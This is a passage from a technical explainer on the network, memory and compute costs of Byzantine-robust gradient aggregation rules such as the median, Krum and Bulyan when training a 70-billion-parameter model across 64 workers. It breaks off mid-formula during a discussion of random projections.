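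Most large clusters connect their GPUs through layers of switches, where distance matters less but the number of simultaneous transfers matters more. Each of the 2,048 GPUs in the running example sends to one other GPU in a ring but to 63 in the all-to-all, so the all-to-all creates 129,024 separate flows. *MonkeyTree* (2026), which studies clusters shared by several training jobs, notes that ring algorithms produce the sparsest traffic pattern. It also finds that traffic between model replicas makes up most of the traffic entering the network. For two common models, it was 7.5 and 29.4 times larger than the traffic between successive groups of layers. Changing how replicas exchange gradients therefore affects most of the network's load.

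An all-to-all tends to congest the switches in the middle of the network, and routing traffic along other paths can relieve them. When many machines send to the same receiver at once, a pattern called incast, the bottleneck is the last switch before the receiver, and rerouting doesn't help because every path goes through that switch. A central server creates an incast on every step. An all-to-all can also create one if all 64 workers begin with shard 1. Workers can avoid this by staggering their transfers, with worker 1 starting at shard 2, worker 2 at shard 3 and so on.

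*Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* (Piarulli, Faltelli and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects on three supercomputers. In each test, half the nodes ran a collective operation while the other half generated competing traffic.

- On CRESCO8, a ring all-gather fell to 45% of its normal speed in the worst cases with all-to-all traffic in the background, and to 60% with incast. An all-to-all slowed down by up to 5 times and 25 times respectively.
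- On Leonardo, all-to-all traffic in the background had little effect on the ring all-gather, but incast made it more than five times slower.
- On LUMI, the ring all-gather stayed close to its normal speed in both cases.

The all-to-all was clearly the more fragile operation on CRESCO8. That machine has less capacity between its switches than between the switches and the nodes, and the largest tests used a third of its main partition. At 32 nodes or fewer, steady all-to-all traffic had little effect. The messages were also at most 16 MiB, whereas each GPU in the running example exchanges 4.4 GB per step. The results are a reason to test a cluster before relying on the byte count, but they can't be used to predict the size of a slowdown.

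### Switches that add

Some networks can do part of the summing. *EPIC* (Yuan, Nie et al., 2026) specifies a protocol for Ethernet switches that add up the data passing through them and copy the result to all recipients. On a hardware testbed, this made collective operations up to 1.59 times as fast and training up to 1.38 times as fast. With such switches, a worker would send its update once and receive the sum once, 140 GB in each direction instead of the ring's 276 GB.

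A rule that needs individual values can't use the adding, but it can still use the copying, because every worker needs the same finished shards. Each worker would then send 140 GB and receive 276 GB, nearly twice what it would receive with a sum.

The difference is larger on the links above a switch. Suppose eight of the 64 workers share a switch. If the switch adds their updates together, it sends 140 GB upwards. If the updates stay separate, each worker sends a total of 122.5 GB to the 56 workers elsewhere, so the switch sends 980 GB upwards.

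The same thing happens inside a node when several workers share it, which caused a problem for the first version of ZeRO++. The running example avoids this because a worker with 32 GPUs usually fills several nodes. But if a smaller model fits on one GPU and each node holds 16 single-GPU workers, keeping their updates separate would send up to 16 times as much data between nodes as a ring would.

### Several sites

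The traffic causes the most delay on the slow links between data centres. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman et al., 2026) reports that training runs with tens of thousands of GPUs now extend over several data centres, and that operators commonly place whole model replicas at different sites. Gradients must then cross long-distance links, which usually have less capacity than the machines at either end could fill. Hierarchical all-reduce limits this traffic by summing gradients within each site before sending anything to another.

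Suppose the 64 workers are spread over four sites, with 16 at each. If every update stays separate, a worker sends 48 of its 64 pieces to other sites, or 105 GB. The whole site sends

$$16\times 48\times 2.19\ \text{GB}\approx 1.68\ \text{TB}.$$

If the site adds its 16 updates first, it has a single 140 GB sum. It keeps the quarter its own workers are responsible for and sends out the other 105 GB. Sending the updates separately therefore multiplies the traffic by 16, the number of workers per site.

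| Reduction phase | Each site sends | What the other sites receive |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-all among 64 workers | 1.68 TB | 16 individual updates |
| Ring that visits the sites in order | 138 GB | running sums |
| Sum within the site first | 105 GB | one sum of 16 updates |

Returning the results takes less traffic. Each site can send its 35 GB of the finished vector once to each of the other three sites, which distribute it locally. This adds 105 GB in either case, bringing the totals to about 1.79 TB with separate updates and 210 GB with sums. In a simulation by Scazzariello and colleagues, each exit switch has two 400 Gb/s links. At that capacity, the reduction phase alone would take about 17 seconds with separate updates and one second with sums.

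Sending separate updates also increases the number of long-distance flows. Each site's workers need 768 connections to workers elsewhere, compared with 48 if the site sums the updates first and each worker sends part of the total. In a simulation by Scazzariello and colleagues, a 250 MB transfer from a remote site collided with a local all-to-all on arrival. The receiving switch dropped about 91% of the transfer's packets, and the transfer took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8. The exchange finishes only when its slowest transfer does, so more transfers make a delay more likely.

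Summing the updates within each site first avoids most of this traffic, but the other sites can then judge only the site as a whole. A single Byzantine worker can turn its site's sum into anything, and rejecting that sum discards a quarter of the batch, including the work of 15 honest workers. With only four updates to compare instead of 64, a median can tolerate one bad site, but the original conditions for Krum and Bulyan don't allow even that. No rule can tolerate two bad sites, because they would be half of the total. If two of the 64 workers fail at random, there is a 76% chance that they are at different sites.

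A compromise is to apply a robust rule twice. Each site takes the coordinate-wise median of its own 16 updates over its fast local network and sends out only the result, which still takes 105 GB. The sites then take the median of the four results. If the machines computing the medians are honest, an attacker needs 8 of a site's 16 workers to control that site's result, and needs to control two sites' results to control the final median. The scheme therefore tolerates any 15 Byzantine workers, while a single median over all 64 updates would tolerate 31.

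Another option is to keep the updates separate and exchange them less often. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small language model across three supercomputers, with each site training alone for 1,000 steps before sharing its total change. Communication added only 6% overhead, but the model reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training at a single site. With one exchange every 1,000 steps, the 1.68 TB that each site sends in the running example would average 1.68 GB per step.

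## Memory and arithmetic for many copies of a huge gradient

The machine that applies a robust rule has to store many updates at once and do more arithmetic than summing them requires, regardless of how the updates are sent. To compute a mean, by contrast, a server can add each update to a running total as it arrives and then discard it, so it never holds more than two vectors.

### Where the cost of each rule comes from

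Computing the mean requires adding n numbers for each of d parameters, so the number of additions grows in proportion to nd. In the running example, it is 4.5 × 10¹².

The coordinate-wise median also takes about nd operations, because a selection algorithm can find the middle of n values without sorting them completely. The trimmed mean needs two selections, one for each cut-off, and then a sum. Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Garfield* that selection algorithms run poorly on GPUs because they branch a lot, while a GPU runs its threads in groups of about 32 that must all execute the same instruction. Their GPU median therefore repeats a small step that puts three values in order without branching. Computing the median this way takes about nd operations at best and n²d at worst.

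A sorting network also avoids branches, since it makes the same comparisons regardless of the data. A standard one sorts 64 values in 543 steps, each taking the minimum and maximum of two numbers. Sorting the 64 values for each of the 70 billion parameters takes about 7.6 × 10¹³ operations.

Krum's n²d comes from the distances. For each of the 2,016 pairs of workers, every parameter requires a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition:

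$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\times 3d = 2016\times 3\times 70\times 10^{9}\approx 4.2\times 10^{14}.$$

Scoring the workers then uses only the 64 by 64 table of distances, so the amount of arithmetic doesn't depend on d. Multi-Krum also averages the selected updates, which adds at most another nd operations.

The geometric median has no exact formula, so it has to be approached step by step. The usual method, Weiszfeld's algorithm, repeatedly takes a weighted average in which nearby updates count for more:

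$$v \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i x_i/\|x_i-v\|}{\sum_i 1/\|x_i-v\|}.$$

Each iteration of the geometric median computes n distances and one weighted sum, which takes about 5nd, or 2.2 × 10¹³, operations. Nineteen iterations take as many operations as computing all of Krum's distances. A pass of centred clipping takes about as many operations as one iteration of the geometric median.

Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to a shrinking set of updates. In the running example it makes 52 selections, and recomputing the distances each time would take 43,394 distance calculations instead of 2,016. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by computing the distances once and updating only the scores, which keeps the total at n²d. Bulyan's second stage, which works on each parameter separately, adds a term of order nd.

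*Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) presents Multi-Bulyan, which uses more of the honest updates. Each round records the update with the best score and the average of all the updates that Multi-Krum would select, then removes the best-scoring update from the pool. For each parameter, the rule finds the median of the best-scoring updates and then averages the values closest to it from the recorded averages. Computing the recorded averages directly takes about 1,600 additions per parameter in the running example, roughly a quarter of the work for the distances.

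Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) averages the subset of n − f updates with the smallest distance between its two most distant members. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) uses it in a system called ByzSGD. For f = 6 there are 75 million possible subsets, but the search needs only the finished table of distances. Checking all 1,653 distances in every subset takes 1.2 × 10¹¹ steps, far fewer than computing the table. The search becomes impractical for larger f. With f = 15 there are 1.6 × 10¹⁴ subsets, and checking them all would take over 400 times as many steps as computing the distances.

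| Rule | Cost grows with | Operations in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | nd | 4.5 × 10¹² |
| Centred clipping, one pass | nd | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
| Geometric median, one iteration | nd | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
| Median or trimmed mean | nd by selection | 7.6 × 10¹³ with a sorting network |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | n²d | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| MDA, f = 6 | n²d plus the number of subsets | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Bulyan, distances computed once | n²d | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
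| Multi-Bulyan, distances computed once | n²d | 6 × 10¹⁴ |

For a fixed number of workers n, the number of operations in Multi-Bulyan grows linearly with d, as it does for averaging. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault describe it as linear in d, but this omits the factor that depends on n. With 64 workers, computing the distances alone takes about 94 times as many operations as computing the mean. Rules with stronger guarantees in high dimensions have tended to need even more computation, although *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents one whose running time is close to nd.

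### How much memory the updates take

A central server that collects all 64 updates before applying its rule needs 64 × 140 GB = 8.96 TB of memory, or twice that if it converts them to 32 bits. If the workers exchange full updates in an all-gather, each worker needs 8.96 TB, or 280 GB for each of its 32 GPUs. That is about seven times the 39 GB of training state each GPU already holds.

With an all-to-all, a shard owner that waits for all its data holds 64 versions of a 2.19 GB shard, or 140 GB. Each of its GPUs then stores 4.4 GB, which adds 11% to the training state. Peak memory may rise by less than 4.4 GB per GPU, because the buffers fill during the backward pass, while the GPUs are freeing the intermediate results saved from the forward pass.

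A coordinate-wise rule can manage with far less, because it can finish each layer as soon as that layer's gradients arrive. If the model has 80 equal layers, each layer has 875 million parameters and each worker owns 13.7 million of them. The 64 versions take up

$$64\times 13.7\times 10^{6}\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 1.75\ \text{GB}.$$

The owner computes the medians, keeps 27 MB of results and reuses the buffer for the next layer. Receiving one layer while processing another requires a second buffer, which brings the total to 3.5 GB per worker, or 109 MB per GPU.

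Real models also have parts that are larger than an ordinary layer. *Covenant-72B*, a 2026 report by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, describes a model with 80 layers that is nearly the same size as the running example. Its token table assigns a vector of 8,192 numbers to each of 262,208 tokens, for a total of 2.15 billion parameters. With 64 workers, each owner would need 4.3 GB to hold its part of this table all at once. A coordinate-wise rule can process the table in smaller pieces because it computes the result for each parameter independently.

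With distance-based rules, the owner can't free any of the 140 GB until the last layer has arrived, and for the geometric median it must reread the data in every iteration.

As published, Multi-Bulyan needs still more memory because it stores one array for the best-scoring updates and another for the averages. With 50 vectors in each, a central server would need an extra 7 TB for the averages alone. The scores determine which updates go into each average, so once the server has the scores, it could compute the averages for a few parameters at a time and discard them after use, without storing them all.

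Some robust methods also need extra memory on the workers. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026), each worker keeps its own momentum, a running average of its past gradients, and sends that instead of its latest gradient. This momentum takes 280 GB per worker in 32-bit numbers. Workers in the running example already store a complete optimiser state, so their own momentum could replace the shared momentum without using more memory. But if a run shards its optimiser state over all 64 workers, each one stores only 4.4 GB of momentum, and giving each worker its own momentum would take 64 times as much.

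### The arithmetic compared with a training step

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For a step on T = 4 million tokens, this gives

$$6\,d\,T = 6\times 70\times 10^{9}\times 4\times 10^{6}\approx 1.7\times 10^{18}.$$

The 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations for all pairwise distances are 0.025% of that. Even if Bulyan needlessly recomputed the distances for every selection, it would need only about 0.5%.

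The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison:

$$\frac{\tfrac{3}{2}\,n(n-1)\,d}{6\,d\,T}=\frac{n(n-1)}{4T}.$$

The share of a training step's arithmetic that distance rules use therefore grows with the number of workers, but not with the size of the model. With 1,000 workers and the same 4 million tokens, computing the distances would take about 6% of the step's arithmetic.

These percentages also assume that the GPUs share the work. If each of the 2,048 GPUs sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they finish the training step in about two seconds, and computing the distances would take each of them half a millisecond. A central server with a single GPU would need about a second to compute the distances, even if its memory could hold the updates, and the workers would be idle while they waited.

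In practice, neither case would run at that rate. Sorting and distance calculations do little arithmetic for each number they read, so GPU memory speed usually sets the limit. If the memory delivers 3 TB per second, reading each GPU's 4.4 GB of values once takes 1.5 milliseconds. But a simple program that handles one pair of workers at a time reads every value 63 times, or 276 GB in total, which takes 92 milliseconds. Computing the distances this way adds about 4.5% to the two-second step, although it accounts for only 0.025% of the arithmetic.

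Handling all the pairs together avoids most of this, by using the identity

$$\|x_i-x_j\|^2=\|x_i\|^2+\|x_j\|^2-2\,\langle x_i,x_j\rangle .$$

The inner products ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ form an n by n table called the Gram matrix. GPUs can compute it as an ordinary matrix multiplication, which reads each value from memory about once. The multiplication does about 64 operations per byte, while a GPU capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second could do more than 300 per byte at the same memory speed, so memory remains the bottleneck. The identity also loses some precision when two updates are nearly equal, because it subtracts large numbers to get a small one.

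A GPU can also compute a median by reading each value from memory only once, if it keeps all 64 values for a parameter close to its arithmetic units while it sorts them. General-purpose sorting routines may access memory many times.

The operation counts are good evidence that robust rules don't need much more computing power than training already uses. They are much weaker evidence of how long the rules take, which also depends on how well the software uses memory and how long it waits for data. With efficient software, running the rules takes less time than the exchange itself, which takes about 170 milliseconds.

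### What early systems measured

Four studies from 2019 and 2020 measured how long these rules take to run. All four came from a group at EPFL, a Swiss university, and used models hundreds to thousands of times smaller than today's large language models.

| System | Where aggregation happens | Hardware | Number of updates | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggregaThor | one trusted server | CPUs, 10 Gb/s Ethernet | 19 | mainly 1.75 million |
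| ByzSGD | up to 6 replicated servers | CPUs, two 10 Gb/s links per machine | up to 20 | 80,000 to 63 million |
| Garfield | one server, several servers or every worker | CPUs or GPUs | mainly 18 (CPU) or 10 (GPU) | 80,000 to 129 million |
| Multi-Bulyan timing test | one GPU, without a network | GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | 7 to 39 | 0.1 to 10 million |

AggregaThor added robust rules to Google's TensorFlow software. Damaskinos and colleagues measured how long a small image classifier took to reach half its final accuracy with no attacker present. Ordinary TensorFlow took 3 minutes and 9 seconds, Multi-Krum was 19% slower, and Bulyan was 43% slower. Plain averaging inside AggregaThor was 7% slower than ordinary TensorFlow, so the robust rules account for only part of the slowdown.

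Aggregation took up 27% of the running time with Multi-Krum, 35% with the median and 52% with Bulyan. The median needs less arithmetic than Multi-Krum but was slower, which shows how much the implementation matters. Damaskinos and colleagues expected these shares to fall for models whose gradients take longer to compute. When they tested a larger network, ResNet-50, Multi-Krum and Bulyan did scale better as workers were added. The server in the main test had to hold 19 gradients of 7 MB each, or about 133 MB in all, while the running example has 67,000 times as much data.

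ByzSGD removes the need to trust a single server by having every worker send its gradient to several. Each server applies MDA, and the servers periodically exchange their models and take a median to stop them drifting apart. TensorFlow reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds, and the slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer. The overhead measured by updates per second ranged from 24% to 176% when messages were guaranteed to arrive within a known time, and from 28% to 220% when they weren't.

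Garfield supports several designs, so it can be used to measure which steps add time. In a breakdown for ResNet-50, which has 23.5 million parameters, communication caused more than 75% of the overhead and robust aggregation less than 11%. AggregaThor's much larger aggregation shares are consistent with these figures because they are fractions of the total time rather than the added time, and because ResNet-50 is 13 times as large as AggregaThor's main model.

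Guerraoui and colleagues also found that the relative overhead rose with model size at first and then levelled off. This is expected when computation, communication and aggregation all grow in proportion to d. The number of machines mattered more. When every worker exchanged gradients with every other worker, communication time grew with the square of the number of workers, and in the worst case training was about 12 times slower than with the ordinary software.

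Many of these results depend on central servers. AggregaThor's 19% and 43% include the time workers spend waiting for one machine to do all the aggregation, work that 64 shard owners would divide among themselves. In ByzSGD and Garfield's multi-server designs, much of the extra communication comes from sending every gradient to each server. An all-to-all avoids this duplication, but the shard owners are also workers, and a Byzantine owner can falsify the result for its shard, which is the problem replicated servers were meant to solve.

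Robust aggregation loses accuracy because it discards or distorts honest gradients, and this happens with or without a central server. Without any attack, ByzSGD lost about 5% of final accuracy and Garfield lost up to 10%, though diverging servers and outdated gradients may account for part of Garfield's loss. ByzSGD's loss was larger with smaller batches. Language-model runs use far more data per step, so these percentages probably don't apply to them directly.

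The Multi-Bulyan timings cover only the aggregation of random vectors already in a GPU's memory, so they don't bear on the question of servers. The time for Multi-Krum and Multi-Bulyan grew with the square of the number of updates, as expected from the formulas. With 10 million parameters, Multi-Krum was faster than PyTorch's median for up to 17 updates, and Multi-Bulyan for up to 15. With 100,000 parameters, the limits were 7 and 9.

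On the same type of GPU, Garfield's branch-free median was almost as fast as averaging, which took about 8 milliseconds for fewer than 15 vectors of 10 million parameters. PyTorch's routine was probably the bottleneck in the other comparison, which therefore does not show that medians are inherently slow. Neither test reached 64 workers, and Multi-Bulyan could not go beyond 23 because the GPU ran out of fast on-chip memory.

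### The largest models tested

Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) appear to have tested these rules on the largest language models of any work published by late 2026. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models, with about 0.5 billion and 1.2 billion parameters respectively, to classify news articles and questions. They compared Multi-Krum with three other defences, including their own, which uses a neural network to look for updates that don't fit the relationships among the rest.

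The clients exchanged LoRA (low-rank adaptation) updates instead of full gradients. LoRA freezes the original weights and represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 16, a client would send 65,536 numbers instead of 4.2 million. The experiments used seven clients, two of them malicious, and ran on a workstation with a single GPU. They therefore provide no evidence about the network traffic or memory needed for full updates.

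In some rounds, Multi-Krum gave the malicious clients a weight of about 0.20, the same as the honest clients it selected. On the news dataset, the Qwen model reached an average accuracy of 85.7% with Multi-Krum and 89.0% with the new defence. The test was demanding because two of the seven clients were malicious, the most that Krum's original condition allows.

Tests that exchange full-sized vectors use models much smaller than the running example. Malinovsky and colleagues applied robust rules, including the geometric median, to complete momentum vectors in simulated training. Their language model had 38 million parameters, about 1,800 times fewer than the running example. Garfield's largest model, an image classifier from 2020, had 129 million, more than 500 times fewer.

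One run with unvetted participants has reached the size of the running example. Covenant-72B trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. A validator tested how much a sample of the submitted updates improved the model and chose which to include. The participants then scaled the selected updates relative to their median length and averaged them, without applying a median or a distance-based rule to full updates. Lidin and colleagues also compressed the updates by a factor of more than 146, to about 2 GB each, and participants sent them once every 30 training steps.

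## Splitting a rule across shards: what stays exact and what does not

After an all-to-all, shard owners can apply a coordinate-wise rule exactly without further communication, because the result for each parameter depends only on the values for that parameter. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) makes this point about parameters divided among several servers and adds that Krum and the geometric median require the servers to exchange messages.

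Xie and colleagues also tested damage confined to one server. They trained small image classifiers with 20 workers and 20 servers, and multiplied each value arriving at one server by −10²⁰ with a probability of 0.05%. The models kept learning only with the coordinate-wise median and a variant that averages the n − f values nearest the median. In the running example, the same fault at one shard owner would damage about 547,000 values in every update. Krum would have no clean update to choose, but on average only 0.03 of the 64 values for each parameter in that shard would be wrong.

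### Adding up small tables

A distance-based rule can also be exact, at the price of one short exchange. Write $x_i^{(s)}$ for worker i's piece of shard s. Inner products add up over shards just as squared distances do:

$$G_{ij}=\langle x_i,x_j\rangle=\sum_{s=1}^{64}\big\langle x_i^{(s)},x_j^{(s)}\big\rangle .$$

1. Each owner computes the inner products between its 64 pieces. The table is symmetric, so it has 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 different entries.
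2. The owners add their tables in an ordinary all-reduce. In 32-bit numbers, a table takes up 8.3 KB.
3. Every owner now has the full Gram matrix. It computes all the distances, applies the rule and gets the same weights w₁, …, w₆₄ as every other owner.
4. Each owner computes $\sum_i w_i x_i^{(s)}$ for its shard, and an all-gather distributes the results.

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) follows the same order for privacy. Two servers hold secret shares of every gradient and jointly compute the pairwise distances. One server derives the weights from the distances alone, and then both servers compute a single weighted sum.

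Krum gives one worker a weight of 1 and the rest 0, while Multi-Krum gives each of its m selected workers a weight of 1/m. Bulyan's repeated selections also need only the table. Its second stage treats each parameter separately, so each owner can run it on the selected workers' pieces of its shard.

The geometric median looks harder, because Weiszfeld's algorithm measures distances to a point v that moves in every iteration. But v is always a weighted average of the updates, $v=\sum_j a_jx_j$ with weights that add up to 1, so the table already contains what the algorithm needs:

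$$\|x_i-v\|^2=G_{ii}-2\sum_j a_jG_{ij}+\sum_{j,k}a_ja_kG_{jk}.$$

The weights start at $a_j=1/64$. Each iteration computes the 64 distances from this formula and sets each new weight in proportion to $1/\|x_i-v\|$. This takes a few thousand multiplications instead of another pass over all the updates. The owners read the large vectors only twice, to build the table and to compute the final weighted sum.

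Centred clipping needs one more vector in the table, the reference point, which brings the number of entries to 2,145. Call it x₀ and let $c_i=\min(1,\tau/\|x_i-x_0\|)$. One pass gives

$$v=\Big(1-\frac1n\sum_i c_i\Big)x_0+\frac1n\sum_i c_i\,x_i ,$$

which is again a weighted average, now of 65 vectors. By default x₀ is the previous step's output, so each owner can keep its own shard of it. For a single pass, the owners only need the 64 distances to x₀.

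Computing distances from inner products can lose significant precision when two updates are close together. Suppose two updates have length 1 and lie 0.001 apart, so their squared distance is 10⁻⁶. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding the numbers near 2 that the formula subtracts can change the result by almost a quarter. Summing a billion products per shard can add more error. For updates that are even closer, the computed squared distance can be negative. Gradients from different batches should differ by much more than this, but slowly changing vectors such as momentum may not.

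Adding in 64-bit numbers removes most of the error and only doubles the size of the table. Subtracting the same vector from every update also helps, because it shortens the updates without changing the distances between them. The previous step's output is a suitable vector to subtract, unlike the current mean, which one Byzantine worker can make large enough to bring the problem back.

A more serious weakness is that the tables are combined by a plain sum. Under a coordinate-wise rule, a dishonest shard owner can corrupt only its own 64th of the parameters, but under a distance rule it can also report false inner products. These change the total and therefore the weights that all the owners use, so one dishonest owner could get an honest worker rejected on every shard.

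### The wait for the last layer

A distance rule cannot produce its result until the backward pass ends, because a worker whose update has looked ordinary so far can still put very large values in the last piece.

Ordinary training runs that clip the gradient's global norm also wait at this point before updating the parameters. But each worker holds only 2.19 GB of summed gradient while it waits, instead of the 140 GB of separate gradient pieces that a distance rule needs.

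The alternative is to discard the pieces after computing the inner products, and have the workers send their updates again once the weights are available. Each worker multiplies its own update by its weight, and an ordinary ring all-reduce adds the results:

$$\underbrace{138\ \text{GB}}_{\text{all-to-all}}+\underbrace{276\ \text{GB}}_{\text{weighted all-reduce}}\approx 413\ \text{GB per worker (before rounding)}.$$

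At the 1.6 TB/s assumed earlier, the additional 138 GB takes 0.09 seconds to transfer. It can't overlap with the backward pass, which has already finished.

To send its update again in the second pass, a worker must keep it in the meantime, which takes 140 GB, as much memory as the pieces it discarded. Recomputing the gradient would avoid storing the update but repeat most of the step's computation. A second pass therefore makes sense mainly when workers keep a full update anyway, as they do when they send their own momentum.

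It also lets a Byzantine worker send an honest update while the owners measure distances, earn a normal weight and then send something else. In a ring, nobody sees the second version separately. Replacing the ring's reduce-scatter with another all-to-all solves this without increasing the traffic. Before discarding a piece, the owner computes its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a sender can't reproduce with different data. The owner then compares this with the hash of the piece that arrives later. At 32 bytes per worker per layer, the hashes for 80 layers take up 164 KB per owner. If one doesn't match, the owners have to drop that worker, recompute the weights and repeat any sums they have already finished.

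| Exact method | Each worker sends | Main data held until the backward pass ends | Can a worker switch updates unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise rule | 276 GB | one layer's pieces, 1.75 GB | no, it sends only once |
| Distance rule, pieces kept | 276 GB | 64 versions of one shard, 140 GB | no, it sends only once |
| Distance rule, then a weighted ring | 413 GB | the worker's own update, 140 GB | yes |
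| Distance rule, then a second all-to-all with hashes | 413 GB | the worker's own update, 140 GB | no |

Bulyan rules out the weighted ring, because its second stage needs the individual values.

### Selecting separately on each shard or layer

Each owner can avoid the wait by applying Krum or Multi-Krum only to its own pieces, one layer at a time. The owner then needs no table from the others and can reuse its 1.75 GB buffer for the next layer, and the exchange overlaps with the backward pass. However, the selected workers may differ from one piece to the next, so the output may not match that of the original rule.

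Suppose five workers, one of them Byzantine, each send a two-parameter update that is split into two shards of one parameter each. Multi-Krum scores each worker by its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, drops the worker with the highest score and averages the other four.

| | Shard A | Shard B | Score on A alone | Score on B alone | Score on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 |
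| Worker 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Worker 3 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 25 |
| Worker 4 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Worker 5 (Byzantine) | 60 | −2 | 5,305 | 52 | 5,405 |

Whole-vector selection drops worker 5 and returns [8, 6], the mean of the honest updates. Separate selection also drops worker 5 on shard A. On shard B, the honest worker 4 has the highest score, so the rule drops worker 4 and keeps worker 5's value of −2. The result is [8, 2.5].

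Whole-vector selection caught worker 5 only because of the 60. If worker 5 had sent an 8 on shard A, both methods would have dropped worker 4 and returned 2.5 on shard B. Separate selection helps an attacker because being dropped on one shard doesn't exclude it from the others, so it can try a different attack on each.

By one common measure, the worst case is no worse. Allouah and colleagues require the squared error to be at most κ times the average squared deviation of the honest updates. If a rule meets this condition on every shard, adding up the shards gives

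$$\sum_s\big\|F^{(s)}-\bar x_S^{(s)}\big\|^2\le\sum_s\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\big\|x_i^{(s)}-\bar x_S^{(s)}\big\|^2=\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 ,$$

which is the original condition with the same κ. The argument doesn't carry over to rules whose guarantee refers to the largest variance in any one direction, and *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) presents an attack that works on such rules when they run on separate chunks.

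Selecting by layer can improve accuracy. In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) point out that the largest layers dominate whole-vector distances. In one of their networks, the first dense layer had 1.6 million parameters and the first convolutional layer about 600, so the dense layer largely determined which update Krum chose for both.

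They compared the two approaches with no attacker present. Their medoid is the update closest to all the others. The rule they call Bulyan averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores, so it is a form of Multi-Krum.

| Average test accuracy | Whole vector | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 84.4% | 86.5% |
| Medoid, CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 87.7% |
| Five lowest Krum scores, CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 82.8% |
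| Krum, faces, one person per client | 72.4% | 71.2% |
| Medoid, faces, one person per client | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| Five lowest Krum scores, faces, one person per client | 81.0% | 78.9% |

Layerwise selection helped or made no difference when the clients had similar data, and hurt slightly when each client had photographs of a different person. García-Márquez and colleagues report an improvement of up to 16 percentage points, but it came from combining layerwise selection with a different distance measure, based on the angle between updates. They also tested attackers who trained on randomly relabelled data. This attack damages every layer, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker targets only a few layers.

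Their theory uses the criterion that Blanchard and colleagues introduced with Krum, which limits the angle α between the rule's expected output and the true gradient g. They prove that a rule with this property keeps it when applied layer by layer, with α equal to the largest angle for any layer. They also argue that the bound improves, because Krum's formula for α grows with the square root of the dimension. But the formula, as Xie and colleagues restate it, also depends on the length of the gradient:

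$$\sin\alpha=\eta\,\frac{\sqrt{V}}{\|g\|},$$

where V is the expected squared deviation of an honest update and η depends only on n and f. A layer has a smaller V than the whole vector, but its part of g is shorter too. The ratio V/‖g‖² for the whole vector is a weighted average of the ratios for the layers, so the worst layer's ratio is at least as large. By this formula, layerwise selection can leave the bound on α unchanged or make it worse, but it can't improve it. With n = 64 and f = 6, η is about 14.5. The proof then covers only layers in which honest updates typically deviate by less than 7% of the gradient's length, and a layer with a weak gradient can easily fail that test.

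The case for filtering by layer is stronger when the attack is confined to one layer. *Celtibero* (2024) detects and removes poisoned updates separately in each layer, because a pattern in a single layer can go unnoticed among all the weights. Separate selection also tolerates faults scattered across shards. If every update has one damaged piece but no shard has more than f of them, each shard owner still has enough good pieces to choose from, while whole-vector selection has no undamaged update to choose from. Centred clipping can also run separately on each shard, though a dishonest shard owner remains a threat unless other workers verify its result.

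### Estimating distances from random projections

A random projection multiplies each update by a matrix P with k rows of random numbers, where k is far smaller than d. All workers use the same matrix. With suitable scaling, distances between the short vectors are close to the original ones with high probability:

$$(1-\epsilon)\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2\le\|Px_i-Px_j\|^2\le(1+\epsilon)\,\|x_i-x_j\|^2 .$$

Here ϵ is the relative error, unrelated to the fraction of Byzantine workers.

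Projection saves little when shard owners already have the individual pieces, because the exact table requires only 8.3 KB of traffic per owner. It saves more if each worker projects its own update and sends the short vector first. The workers can then agree on the weights before any full update moves, and a single weighted ring all-reduce completes the step with 276 GB of traffic instead of 413 GB. Each worker must still finish its backward pass and keep its own update until the weights are ready.

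How many numbers must a worker send? *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* uses k = log d / ϵ² with ϵ = 0.1. For 70 billion parameters that is about 2,500 numbers, and its formula bounds the probability of a larger error in any one inner product by

$$\frac{4}{d^{\,0.225}}\approx 1.5\%.$$

That is too high when a rule compares 2,016 pairs on every step. The same formula gives about 6,000 numbers, or 24 KB, if all the pairs must be accurate 99% of the time.

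Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, use a stricter condition that preserves the length of every linear combination of the updates, including the moving centre of the geometric median:

$$k\ge\frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\Big(n+2\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big),$$

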